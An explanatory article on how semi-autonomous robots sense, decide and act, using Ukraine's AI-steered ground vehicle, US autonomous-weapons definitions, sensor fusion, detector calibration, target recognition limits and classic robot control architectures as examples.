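# Semi-autonomous robots that sense, decide and act, and how combat robots improve with experience

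## What a semi-autonomous robot is

A semi-autonomous robot performs some stages of its task alone while a person keeps others, such as choosing the goal or approving an action. Examples include warehouse carts, planetary rovers and some combat robots. Combat robots are uncrewed ground, air or sea vehicles, armed or unarmed, that armies use in fighting. A semi-autonomous robot runs a control loop in which it senses its surroundings, processes that information, decides what to do next and acts, often repeating the loop many times a second. Engineers can assign any of these stages to software and leave the rest to people, so calling a machine "autonomous" doesn't specify which stages it performs alone.

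On 28 October 2026, the "Lava" regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard, announced that a ground vehicle controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) had completed a supply mission in combat conditions (ZAXID.NET, *Полк «Лава» вперше випробував наземного робота зі ШІ в бойових умовах*). The route, in the Kharkiv sector of eastern Ukraine, was 20 kilometres long. The vehicle drove 93% of it by itself, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres by remote control.

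*93% of route without operator* (Censor.NET, 2026) reports the regiment's explanation of how this worked. Before the trip, another ground vehicle scanned the route with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and its readings were turned into a 3D model of the terrain. The cargo vehicle then followed that model. Its cameras detected the road, the roadsides and any obstacles, and the software chose how to drive. An operator watched the trip and took over where necessary, and could also adjust the route or set the speed for a stretch. The company Apex AI develops the software, and the regiment helped set the requirements and test the system in the field.

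The vehicle steered itself along a road that another machine had already surveyed, on an errand that people had chosen, with a person watching. "Autonomous" therefore describes the steering and not much else. Self-steering is still useful because remote driving takes hours of concentration and a single mistake can lose the mission, as the corps to which the regiment belongs explained in Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. Accounts of the mission also tend to understate the human role. In a post quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Українські військові вперше провели бойову операцію з НРК на автопілоті*, the regiment boasted of almost 20 kilometres without an operator, though the same article describes an operator who monitored the vehicle and could step in. The news agency UNIAN later wrote that the vehicle had gone nearly 20 kilometres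 "without human intervention", which the regiment's figure of 1.4 kilometres contradicts.

The unit and its corps say this was the first mission of its kind, but outsiders have no good way to check whether another unit did the same earlier without announcing it. At most it was the first in combat. More than a year before, American soldiers had used self-driving vehicles from Overland AI in 15 exercise missions, according to the company's account in Santora (2025), *AI on the battlefield*.

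### How many ground robots there are, and who drives them

Ground robots were routine in Ukraine well before that run. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August and 31,398 in October. It attributes the January and August figures to the National Guard alone and the October figure to the armed forces as a whole, which would make them impossible to compare, but the attribution is probably a slip. A Vietnamese report, Soha's *Ukraine lần đầu triển khai robot AI tự hành trên chiến trường*, gives the same January and August numbers for Ukraine's defence forces in general. The numbers also fit President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's April 2026 claim of more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 7,300 a month, which Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko reported for CNN in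 *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. If the figures are comparable, monthly use roughly quadrupled between January and October.

Zelenskyy said in April that Ukraine planned to contract at least 50,000 ground vehicles during 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots*. These vehicles still do only a small part of some jobs, and UA.News puts their share of medical evacuations at 0.3% at most. They are easy to hit because they move slowly and mostly over open ground. A platoon commander cited by UNIAN says their cost matters when the enemy destroys three or four in a week.

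People drove the robots on nearly all of these trips. The monthly counts do not separate remotely driven trips from self-driving ones, but the descriptions all support this conclusion. In July 2025, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* called the machines remotely operated and "not autonomous", and quoted Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, a commander with the Da Vinci Wolves battalion: "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." Kottasová and colleagues described remotely controlled vehicles in April 2026. In October 2026, the military writer Mick Ryan noted that the vehicles in a well-known robot assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 needed human operators. The Lava regiment's claim is further evidence, because if its run really was the first of its kind, then tens of thousands of earlier missions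 that year had someone at the controls for most of the way.

### The four stages

Sensing is collecting raw measurements, such as camera images, laser distances or the number of turns a wheel has made. Processing converts them into a description useful for driving, for example that the road bends left, that there is a crater ahead or that the vehicle is half a metre off its line. Deciding is choosing the next action based on that description and the goal, which the software does by computing an output, not by deliberating. Acting is carrying out that action with the motors, brakes and other moving parts.

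In a remotely driven vehicle, the camera senses and the motors act without help, while the person at the screen does the two stages in between. The Lava vehicle's software did both of those stages for steering, while people still decided where to go and why. The deciding stage thus includes decisions of different sizes, which designers can split between person and machine. Each stage can also be automated to different degrees.

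With some attack drones, the pilot picks the target and software handles the last part of the flight. In one such system, described by a Ukrainian drone pilot in Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* (November 2025), the drone locks on to the target's image in its onboard camera and can keep flying towards the target after jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike. According to an April 2026 summary by the technology news site The Decoder of a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, automatic navigation and automatic target recognition were both in use on the battlefield, and humans still made all the attack decisions.

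### What the word means in US weapons policy

Engineers describe a robot by which stages its software performs, but the US military classifies weapons by who selects the target, so "semi-autonomous" has a different meaning in military use. The governing directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

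The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target at the end. Even a "fire and forget" missile, which nobody steers after launch, counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and crews follow procedures meant to make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only that target when it switches on.

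The department also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. These choose their own targets, but their design lets an operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They remain autonomous weapons under the directive, supervision or no supervision. Unarmed vehicles fall outside it altogether, however well they drive themselves. A few machines side by side make the difference between the two senses plainer (the directive binds only the US military, so the Lava vehicle is here purely for comparison):

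| Machine | Division of the work | Class under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven cargo vehicle | A person interprets the picture and steers | None, if unarmed |
| The Lava cargo vehicle | Software steers most of the way; people set the route and watch | None, if unarmed |
| Fire-and-forget missile | A person chooses the target; software does the rest after launch | Semi-autonomous |
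| Base defence system that picks out incoming threats itself | Software performs all four stages; an operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised |

An engineer would call the missile in flight more autonomous than the Lava vehicle. But under the directive, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon and the vehicle is not a weapon.

The hard cases concern the phrase "specific target group". In the department's examples, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. So an operator who sends a weapon against one column of tanks has selected the target, while an operator who sends it against any tank of a given model has left the selection to the machine. The text sets no limit on how far a formation may scatter, or how long ago the operator may have seen it, before it stops being the group the operator chose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s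 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than start again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

### In, on and out of the loop

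In public debate about military robots, people mostly use another set of terms. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take a given action until a person initiates or approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and no person can intervene.

Each term applies to a single action, so several can apply to the same robot. On the Lava run, people were in the loop for the choice of errand and on the loop for the steering. A lost connection can be enough to move people from on the loop to out of it. The regiment sees an advantage in the vehicle depending less on a constant connection through the Starlink satellite service. But if the connection drops and the vehicle drives on, nobody can intervene on that stretch, and the human is out of the loop for the steering, whatever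 the plan was. A cargo vehicle might end up in a ditch. More is at stake with the drone that flies on through jamming, because its pilot approved the target and can no longer call off the attack.

Ukrainian officers and officials mostly say that a person should stay in the loop when robots use weapons. "The final decision must always be made by a human," Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed ground robots, told Kottasová and colleagues. He doubted that software could reliably tell friend from foe. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, is keener on autonomy, but he told the Associated Press, in remarks that UNIAN carried, that the aim was effectiveness, not 100 percent autonomy.

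US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the policy and that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, made the same point about the revised policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The policy requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as "appropriate" is open to argument.

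American thinking may also be moving away from the in-the-loop model. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters reviewed and that was approved in April 2026 without public notice. The doctrine contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may even require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which may be consistent with the doctrine, depending on which decisions count as critical.

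### The vocabulary of machine learning

Modern robots do much of their processing and deciding with neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. It multiplies them by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. It repeats these steps layer after layer until it produces a few numbers, perhaps a steering angle and a speed. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, far too many to set by hand.

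Training sets the network's parameters. In the simplest kind of training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. The finished network is a trained model.

A policy, π, is the rule that maps what the robot perceives to what it does, written a = π(o; θ), where a is the action, o the observation and θ the parameters. If a skilled human driver has recorded what to do in each situation, training can use those recordings as the right answers. Often no such recordings exist, so engineers write a reward instead, a number that measures how well the learning system did. Training then searches for the parameters that maximize the expected total reward.

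The points assigned to each outcome affect which behaviour training favours. Suppose a cargo robot earns 1 point per metre, loses 0.1 points per second and loses 50 points if it tips over. A careful run of 100 metres in 50 seconds scores 95. A fast run over the same distance in 20 seconds scores 98 if the robot stays upright. If it tips over at the end of one fast run in ten, the fast average falls to 93, and training will favour the careful style. If the penalty for tipping is only 20 points, the fast style averages 96, and training will favour that instead.

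A robot that learns by trial and error has to tip over many times before it can stay upright. Engineers therefore run much of this training in a simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where accidents do no damage.

After training, engineers usually freeze the model, so its parameters do not change during use. A frozen model can still turn left at one bend and right at the next because its observations differ, but the rule connecting observation to action stays the same. If all the training images came from summer and the robot meets snow, it still applies the rule it learned from those images. Engineers call this difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

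### Three things that people call learning

Newspapers and manufacturers say that a robot "learns" in at least three situations, and they differ in who or what does the changing.

Sometimes engineers train a robot's model once, freeze it and install it before the robot leaves the factory. The drone pilot in the Telegraph India article seems to have meant something like this when he said that his guidance system had been trained on cars and motorcycles. Such a system may be very capable, but it does not improve with experience.

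Robots probably improve more often through new versions of their model. Engineers select and label the robots' recordings, train a new model on them, test it and send it out. When the recordings come from many robots and the new version goes back to all of them, this is called fleet learning, which is usually what people mean when they say that combat robots improve with experience. Kottasová and colleagues mention that Ukraine trains models for uncrewed systems on real battlefield data. Each robot's model stays fixed between updates, and the fleet improves because people and computers behind the front keep replacing it.

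A robot can also change its own behaviour during use, within seconds or minutes and without an engineer, which is called on-board adaptation. For example, a walking robot may alter its gait after a leg is damaged. This kind of change comes closest to the everyday sense of learning, but it also makes the robot harder to vouch for, because an hour after testing it may no longer behave as it did when the testers approved it.

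A change in behaviour is not enough to tell these apart, because new information can also change behaviour. The Lava vehicle needs a 3D model of each route it drives, and with a new 3D model it will take a road it has never taken before. But the 3D model is an input, and a frozen policy can use different inputs without changing itself. In its announcement, the regiment did not say whether Apex AI retrains its software on recordings of such trips, so outsiders can't tell whether the vehicle's next run will benefit from this one.

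## How a robot senses and interprets its surroundings

To use a stored 3D model of a road, like the one the Lava vehicle followed, the software must work out where the vehicle is on the road. It must also detect anything that has appeared since the survey, such as a fallen tree or a person. The software infers both from sensor measurements of brightness, time or acceleration, always with some error.

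### From raw signals to a position

A camera records the brightness and colour of each pixel, but a single image contains no distances. A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a pulse returns after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the reflecting surface is 30 metres away. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rate of turn hundreds of times a second and needs no signal from outside the vehicle. A satellite receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites, usually to within a few metres under an open sky.

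Sensor fusion combines several such measurements into one estimate. Suppose the satellite receiver places a robot 40 metres along a path, with a typical error of 3 metres, while comparing lidar readings with the map places it at 43 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error (here 1/9 and 1), which gives 42.7 metres with a typical error of about 0.95 metres, slightly better than the lidar alone. This gain is real only if the two errors are independent and the stated error sizes are right. If false radio signals shifted the receiver's figure by 500 metres while its stated error stayed at 3 metres, the combined estimate would move by 50 metres. Engineers therefore usually program the software to reject a reading that differs too much from the others.

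The robot also moves between measurements, and a method called the Bayes filter takes account of that. It stores a probability for every state the robot might be in and repeats two steps:

Predict: bel⁻(xₜ) = Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁)

Update: bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · bel⁻(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the robot's state (for instance, its position and heading) at time step t, uₜ is its movement since the previous step, and zₜ is the new sensor reading. The notation p(a | b) means the probability of a if b is true. The "belief", bel, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, and bel⁻ is that list before the new reading comes in. Σ means adding up over every possible state xₜ₋₁ at the previous step, and η scales the final probabilities so that they add up to 1.

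For example, a delivery robot might start in cell 1 of a path divided into cells, with its position known for certain. Each time it tries to advance one cell, it succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put. After two attempts, the predict step gives probabilities of 0.04 for cell 1, 0.32 for cell 2 and 0.64 for cell 3. The map shows a gatepost beside cell 3 and nowhere else, and the lidar registers a post 90% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when none is. If the lidar now registers a post, the update step multiplies 0.64 by 0.9 and the other two probabilities by 0.1, then rescales all three so they add up to 1. The measurement reduces the uncertainty that moving introduced, raising the probability of cell 3 to 94% and lowering cell 2 to 5% and cell 1 to under 1%.

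Localisation against a real 3D map works the same way with far more numbers. For each candidate position, the software predicts what the lidar or camera should detect there and compares the prediction with the actual reading. A 20-kilometre route has too many possible positions to check them all, so engineers approximate. A Kalman filter keeps only a best estimate and its uncertainty, which is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and the motion is linear. A particle filter keeps a few thousand guesses, moves each one as the robot moves, then copies the guesses that fit the readings and drops the rest. It can track two separate possible positions at once, which helps on a street where every block looks alike.

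### Losing satellite positioning

Jamming blocks satellite signals with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver leaves the Bayes filter with one fewer reading for its update step. If no other reading replaces it, the filter can only predict, and its estimate becomes less certain with every metre the robot moves. In the example above, the probability of the most likely cell fell from 100% to 64% in two moves.

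Position estimates from inertial sensors drift especially fast because the software has to add up acceleration twice to get a position. A constant error b in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, becomes 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Counting wheel turns is steadier, but a 1% error over a route as long as the Lava vehicle's would still put the position estimate off by 200 metres.

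When satellite positioning fails, the robot needs another outside reference. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) lists inertial systems, triangulation from the ground and visual navigation as the alternatives Ukrainian firms use. In visual navigation, the software either measures how ground features shift between images, which lets position errors accumulate, or avoids this drift by comparing the camera image with stored pictures of the terrain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes Ukrainian long-range drones that match the view below against satellite and terrain data loaded before the flight.

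Height also affects how well a drone's visual system works. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, because images from higher up had too few distinct features. It said better software had raised the limit to 300 metres. The Ukrainian developer ZIR System flew a drone three miles at a test range and back to its starting point without satellite positioning. Both accounts come from the companies, though anyone at ZIR System's test could have checked that the drone returned to its starting point.

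Matching against a map fails if the world has changed since the map was made. Suppose an explosion has removed the gatepost in the earlier example. The robot is in cell 3, but the lidar detects no post, so the update step gives cell 2 a probability of 74% and cell 3 only 16%. The robot's best estimate is then the wrong cell, even though the calculation is correct. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* warns that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain extensively.

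A robot can also build or correct its map as it drives, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Errors can build up because a wrong position estimate puts new landmarks in the wrong place, and those landmarks then make the next position estimate less accurate. When the robot returns to a place already on its map, SLAM software reduces the error by spreading the mismatch between the estimated and mapped positions over the whole loop. A one-way trip doesn't allow this correction, which is a good reason to send a surveying vehicle first.

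### What one detection is worth

The robot's software finds people and objects by passing each camera frame through a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around them and labels them. A civil robot's detector might, for example, report a person in 95% of the frames that contain one (its hit rate) and in 2% of the frames that contain nobody (its false-alarm rate). In this example, a person is present in 1% of all frames.

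Of 10,000 frames, 100 contain a person, and the detector fires in 95 of them. It also fires in 198 of the 9,900 empty frames. Only 95 of the 293 detections are therefore correct, so the probability that a person is present when the detector fires is about 32%. The detector catches 95% of the frames with a person and gives a false alarm in only 2% of the empty ones, but empty frames are so common that false alarms still outnumber correct detections.

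If a second detection were independent of the first, the same 10,000 frames would give about 90 double detections with a person present (100 × 0.95 × 0.95) and about 4 without (9,900 × 0.02 × 0.02). The probability that a person is present would rise to about 96%. This calculation applies the update step of the Bayes filter twice.

But two consecutive camera frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and nearly identical. If a coat on a fence post set off the detector in one frame, it will very probably do so in the next. If a false alarm repeats 80% of the time instead of 2%, and a correct detection repeats 98% of the time, the probability after two detections is 37%, barely above the 32% after one. The update step assumes that once the true state is known, earlier readings don't help predict the next one. That assumption fails when the same coat causes both false alarms. Engineers get more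 information by waiting until the robot has moved and the viewing angle has changed, or by using a sensor that fails for other reasons, such as a thermal camera, which would probably show the coat as cold.

### Confidence scores, and why they fail in snow

For each box, the last layer of a detector's network computes a raw score s for every class it has been trained on. A formula called softmax turns these scores into confidence values that add up to 1: pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where k is the class in question and the sum runs over all classes j. With raw scores of 4 for "person", 1 for "post" and 0 for "background", the confidence for "person" is 94%. Engineers set a confidence threshold, and the software reports only the boxes above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more people.

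The 94% score is not necessarily the probability that the detection is correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the boxes scored near 90% contain what the label says. To check this, engineers sort the detections on labelled images into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct detections. If only 700 of 1,000 boxes scored near 90% are correct, the detector is overconfident by about 20 points in that bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of boxes in each.

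Large networks are often overconfident after training. Engineers can correct this by dividing every raw score by the same number before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. With a divisor of 2, the 94% above becomes 74%, while "person" stays the most likely class. Engineers pick the divisor that fits best on images held back from training, so the correction depends on how representative those images are. If they were all taken in summer, the detector's confidence may be unreliable in other seasons.

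A distribution shift can produce errors with high scores. Suppose that people in the training images mostly appeared as dark upright shapes on a pale path, and that the network came to rely on this pattern. After snowfall, every tree trunk is a dark upright shape on a pale background, and its "person" score may be as high as a real person's. Training lowered the score only for mistakes that occurred in the training images, which included no snowy tree trunks. An unfamiliar object has a similar effect. Softmax must divide 100% among the classes it has, so a scarecrow comes out as some mixture of person, post and background. Smoke tends to cause the opposite error, in which the network scores a real person as background, quite possibly with high confidence. A robot programmed to slow down when confidence is low would not slow down in any of these cases.

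In the person example, if snow raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, the chance that a detection is really a person falls from 32% to 9%. Detections also become less reliable where people are rarer, even if the detector's error rates don't change. With the original error rates, if people appear in only one frame in a thousand, less than 5% of detections are correct. A score or an error rate is therefore of little use without a description of where it was measured.

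### Target recognition in combat robots

Automatic target recognition applies the same kind of detector to military objects. As CSIS describes it, the system scans an area for anything of interest, classifies each object it finds, for example as a vehicle, person or structure, and then tracks it from frame to frame. *Defining Autonomy*, a later CSIS paper from mid-2026, describes the function as already routine in Ukraine.

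The most widely circulated figures on how far away drones can recognise targets come from a CSIS study of March 2025, although The Decoder summarised them as recently as April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) covered the study on the day it came out. According to the study, the recognition distance had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It gives no number of trials and no hit rate or false-alarm rate for target recognition, so the figures show how far away a system can lock on to an object but not how often it is the right one.

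Developers' claims are more precise but no better supported. ZIR System says its module finds and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away and can follow a vehicle moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. The company trained its model on open-source data to recognise classes ranging from tanks and artillery to infantry, minivans and civilian cars. Its test flight without satellite positioning tested navigation, so it is not evidence for or against these claims.

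The coverage does give one error rate for a different kind of sensor, the Ukrainian acoustic network Zvook, which detects drones by their sound. The Decoder reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6% but cautions that manufacturers supplied figures of this sort and that nobody has independently verified them. Even if the number is accurate, it is unclear what it is a percentage of. It could mean that 1.6% of alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6% of intervals with no drone set off an alarm, which could be a nuisance. Two thirds of the alarms from the person detector above were false, even though its false-alarm rate was 2%.

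CSIS reports that recognition works well in controlled settings but gets worse in real fighting. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary cameras and infrared sensors, and dense cities confuse both the algorithms and trained operators. The study is inconsistent about decoys. According to its summary, AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but its list of obstacles includes inflatable tanks and false artillery positions that confuse both algorithms and people. The list is probably more accurate, because firms have little reason to exaggerate their own products' failures. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly concluded that drones with machine learning could do the tasks they had been trained for, but needed people to modify and retrain the model for new or complex surroundings.

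Much of the evidence about Russian drones comes from wreckage, which doesn't depend on manufacturers' claims. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) combines it with Russian documents, Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. She writes that the cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone does not classify objects. An operator marks a target, and the software then follows a moving patch that contrasts with its background. The V2U drone is much more autonomous. Examples that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator, and the software reportedly includes YOLOv5, an open-source object detector. Bondar writes that the drone recognises things by "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification". This is a little odd, since YOLOv5 normally assigns a class to every object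 it detects, and it suggests that outsiders do not yet know exactly how the drone's software processes images. She also reports that Russian accounts credited a Lancet drone with steering itself onto a Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian technical specialists who studied the footage thought the maker had claimed too much, because the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### Telling a fighter from a civilian

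Calibre Defence considers it quite feasible for a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so different from anything else it is likely to meet. But both armies also move soldiers in ordinary cars and vans, and a drone could hardly identify these as military transport without footage of uniformed soldiers getting in. The label "van" is correct whether the vehicle is carrying troops or a family, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

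The question is harder still for people on foot, because their status depends partly on what they are doing and what they intend. Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects soldiers who clearly show that they are surrendering and those who are out of action because of wounds. A soldier can therefore go from being a lawful target to being protected within a second, while wearing the same uniform. A man lying still may be hiding, wounded or asleep. A human observer can consider what happened in the preceding minutes and how people tend to behave when they are afraid, but is still sometimes wrong.

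Camera images often lack the detail a robot needs to interpret them. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers about 1,150 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre, or 60 centimetres per pixel. At that distance, a seven-metre tank is about twelve pixels long, and a standing person is one pixel wide and three high. Tenfold zoom makes the person recognisable, but a raised hand is still only a pixel or two across. Training examples can also be scarce. Photographs of armoured vehicles are plentiful, but footage of people surrendering to a drone is rare, and they do it in many ways, with a white cloth, with empty hands, or by walking where the drone leads them. Even a surrender detector that matched the 95% hit rate of the person detector above would miss one surrendering soldier in twenty.

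Two reported attacks show what happens when software picks targets by appearance. In May 2025, according to Bondar, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of that strike. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna, but found terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. They think an operator chose the station and the software chose the final target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the reporters saw the wreckage of two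 similar drones, not of this one. If the account is right, recognising people better would not have prevented the deaths, because the software was looking for propane tanks and the people were standing nearby.

In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026) worries that such cases will multiply and that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. So far, people have mostly still interpreted what the cameras show. According to Zelenskyy's account in The Decoder, Ukraine took a Russian position in April 2026 with only drones and ground robots, and the Russian soldiers surrendered to the machines. If people were driving these robots, as they were in the Lyptsi assault, the operators had to recognise the surrender on their screens.

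## How a robot decides and acts

A robot's software has to choose each action before its information about the surroundings is out of date. Engineers have organized this process in several ways since the 1960s, usually to fix a particular failure of an earlier design.

One job is enough to compare them. A delivery robot has to cross a yard 30 metres wide, from a gate to a door, at 2 metres per second. When it has gone 10 metres, a worker pushing a trolley comes out from behind a parked van and stops in its path, 4 metres ahead, so the robot will reach her in two seconds if it keeps going.

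### The decision as a calculation

Suppose the only sign of the worker so far is one camera detection, made by the detector from the person example in the previous section. The probability that someone is there is then 32%. The robot can drive on, take a longer way round the van, or edge sideways to look again from a new angle. Engineers have given a direct crossing 10 points, the detour 4 and hitting someone −100, and they deduct 1 point for a second look.

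Driving on is worth 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 100, or −25.2 points on average, against 4 for the detour. The value of a second look is harder to calculate because it depends on what the robot does afterwards. If the second reading is independent of the first, there is a 32% chance that the detector will fire again, and the robot should then take the detour. There is a 68% chance that it will stay silent, which would lower the chance that someone is there to 2.3% and make driving on worth 7.4 points. The second look is therefore worth 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 7.4 − 1, or about 5.3 points, which makes it the best choice even though it brings the robot no nearer to the door.

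This result depends on the points assigned to each outcome. If engineers set the penalty for hitting someone at −1,000, driving on has a worse expected score than the detour even when a second reading detects no one. The second reading can no longer change the decision, so the robot should take the detour at once.

Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the software has only sensor readings to go on, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The best achievable value V of a belief b is

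V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ Σ p(z | b, a) · V(b′) ]

The first sum runs over all states s and gives the expected immediate reward R of action a. The second sum runs over all readings z that might follow, and b′ is the belief after the Bayes filter updates it with the action and the reading. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The robot should take the action that gives the maximum. V appears on both sides because the value of acting now depends on the robot acting well later.

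Nobody solves this equation exactly for a real robot, because the number of possible futures grows too quickly. With three actions and two possible readings, each step multiplies the number of branches by six. Ten steps produce about 60 million branches, and twenty produce nearly 4 million billion. At 20 decisions a second, twenty steps cover one second of driving. A camera also has far more than two possible readings.

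Engineers therefore simplify. Some programs plan only a few seconds ahead and then plan again, and others sample a few thousand possible futures. Many treat the most likely state as certain, which takes little computation and often works well enough. In the yard this would be dangerous, because at 32% the most likely state is still an empty path, and the robot would drive on. It would also have no reason to check again, because the program ignores the uncertainty.

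### Plan first, then move

The oldest arrangement is called sense-plan-act, and its standard example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI in California developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and was connected by radio to a computer too large for the robot to carry. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes five levels of software and hardware around a central model of the robot's world. A planning program called STRIPS combined ready-made actions, such as going to a place or pushing a box, into a sequence that led from the modelled situation to the goal. Another program, PLANEX, carried out the sequence.

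In the yard, a robot of this type measures its surroundings, adds the van and the door to its model, computes a path and starts driving. The path was sensible when the robot computed it, but the worker appeared afterwards, and the robot will hit her if the program follows the path unchanged.

In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) attributes this to two faults. Planning takes time, so the world may have changed before the plan is ready. And when a step has an unexpected result, the robot still carries out the remaining steps, though they were planned for a different situation. Researchers had to chase robots to press the emergency stop button so often that Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome".

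According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, Shakey's PLANEX program kept track of the state of the world and compared it with what each next step required. But if someone appears during a step, a check between steps won't detect them until that step ends. The researchers also made the surroundings unusually easy to model by painting the blocks plain red, grey or white, choosing floor tiles without visible markings and using the lighting to remove most shadows.

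### Reflexes that keep running

Sense-plan-act splits the software by function, so the robot can't move until every part works. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology split it by behaviour instead in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander and the third sends it towards distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors and works without the layers above it. A higher layer can replace some of the signals inside a lower one, which Brooks called subsumption, but the lower layer keeps running.

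The lowest layer treats every object that the robot's sonar detects as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so halving the distance makes the push four times as strong. The next layer adds these pushes to a pull in the desired direction, and the robot follows the sum. In the yard, the trolley starts to bend the robot's course as soon as the sonar detects it. If the trolley is dead ahead and very close, a separate module stops the motors. The program can do all this without identifying the trolley or waiting for a new plan.

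Brooks's robot spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although he noted that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". When people walked in front of it, it took a detour but still reached its original goal. Two people could also herd it through doors by walking towards it, which suggests that a robot that only reacted was easy to redirect.

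The pushes and pulls could also cancel out. When faulty sonar readings placed a goal on the far side of a wall, the robot stood still until another module detected this and started a search for a new goal.

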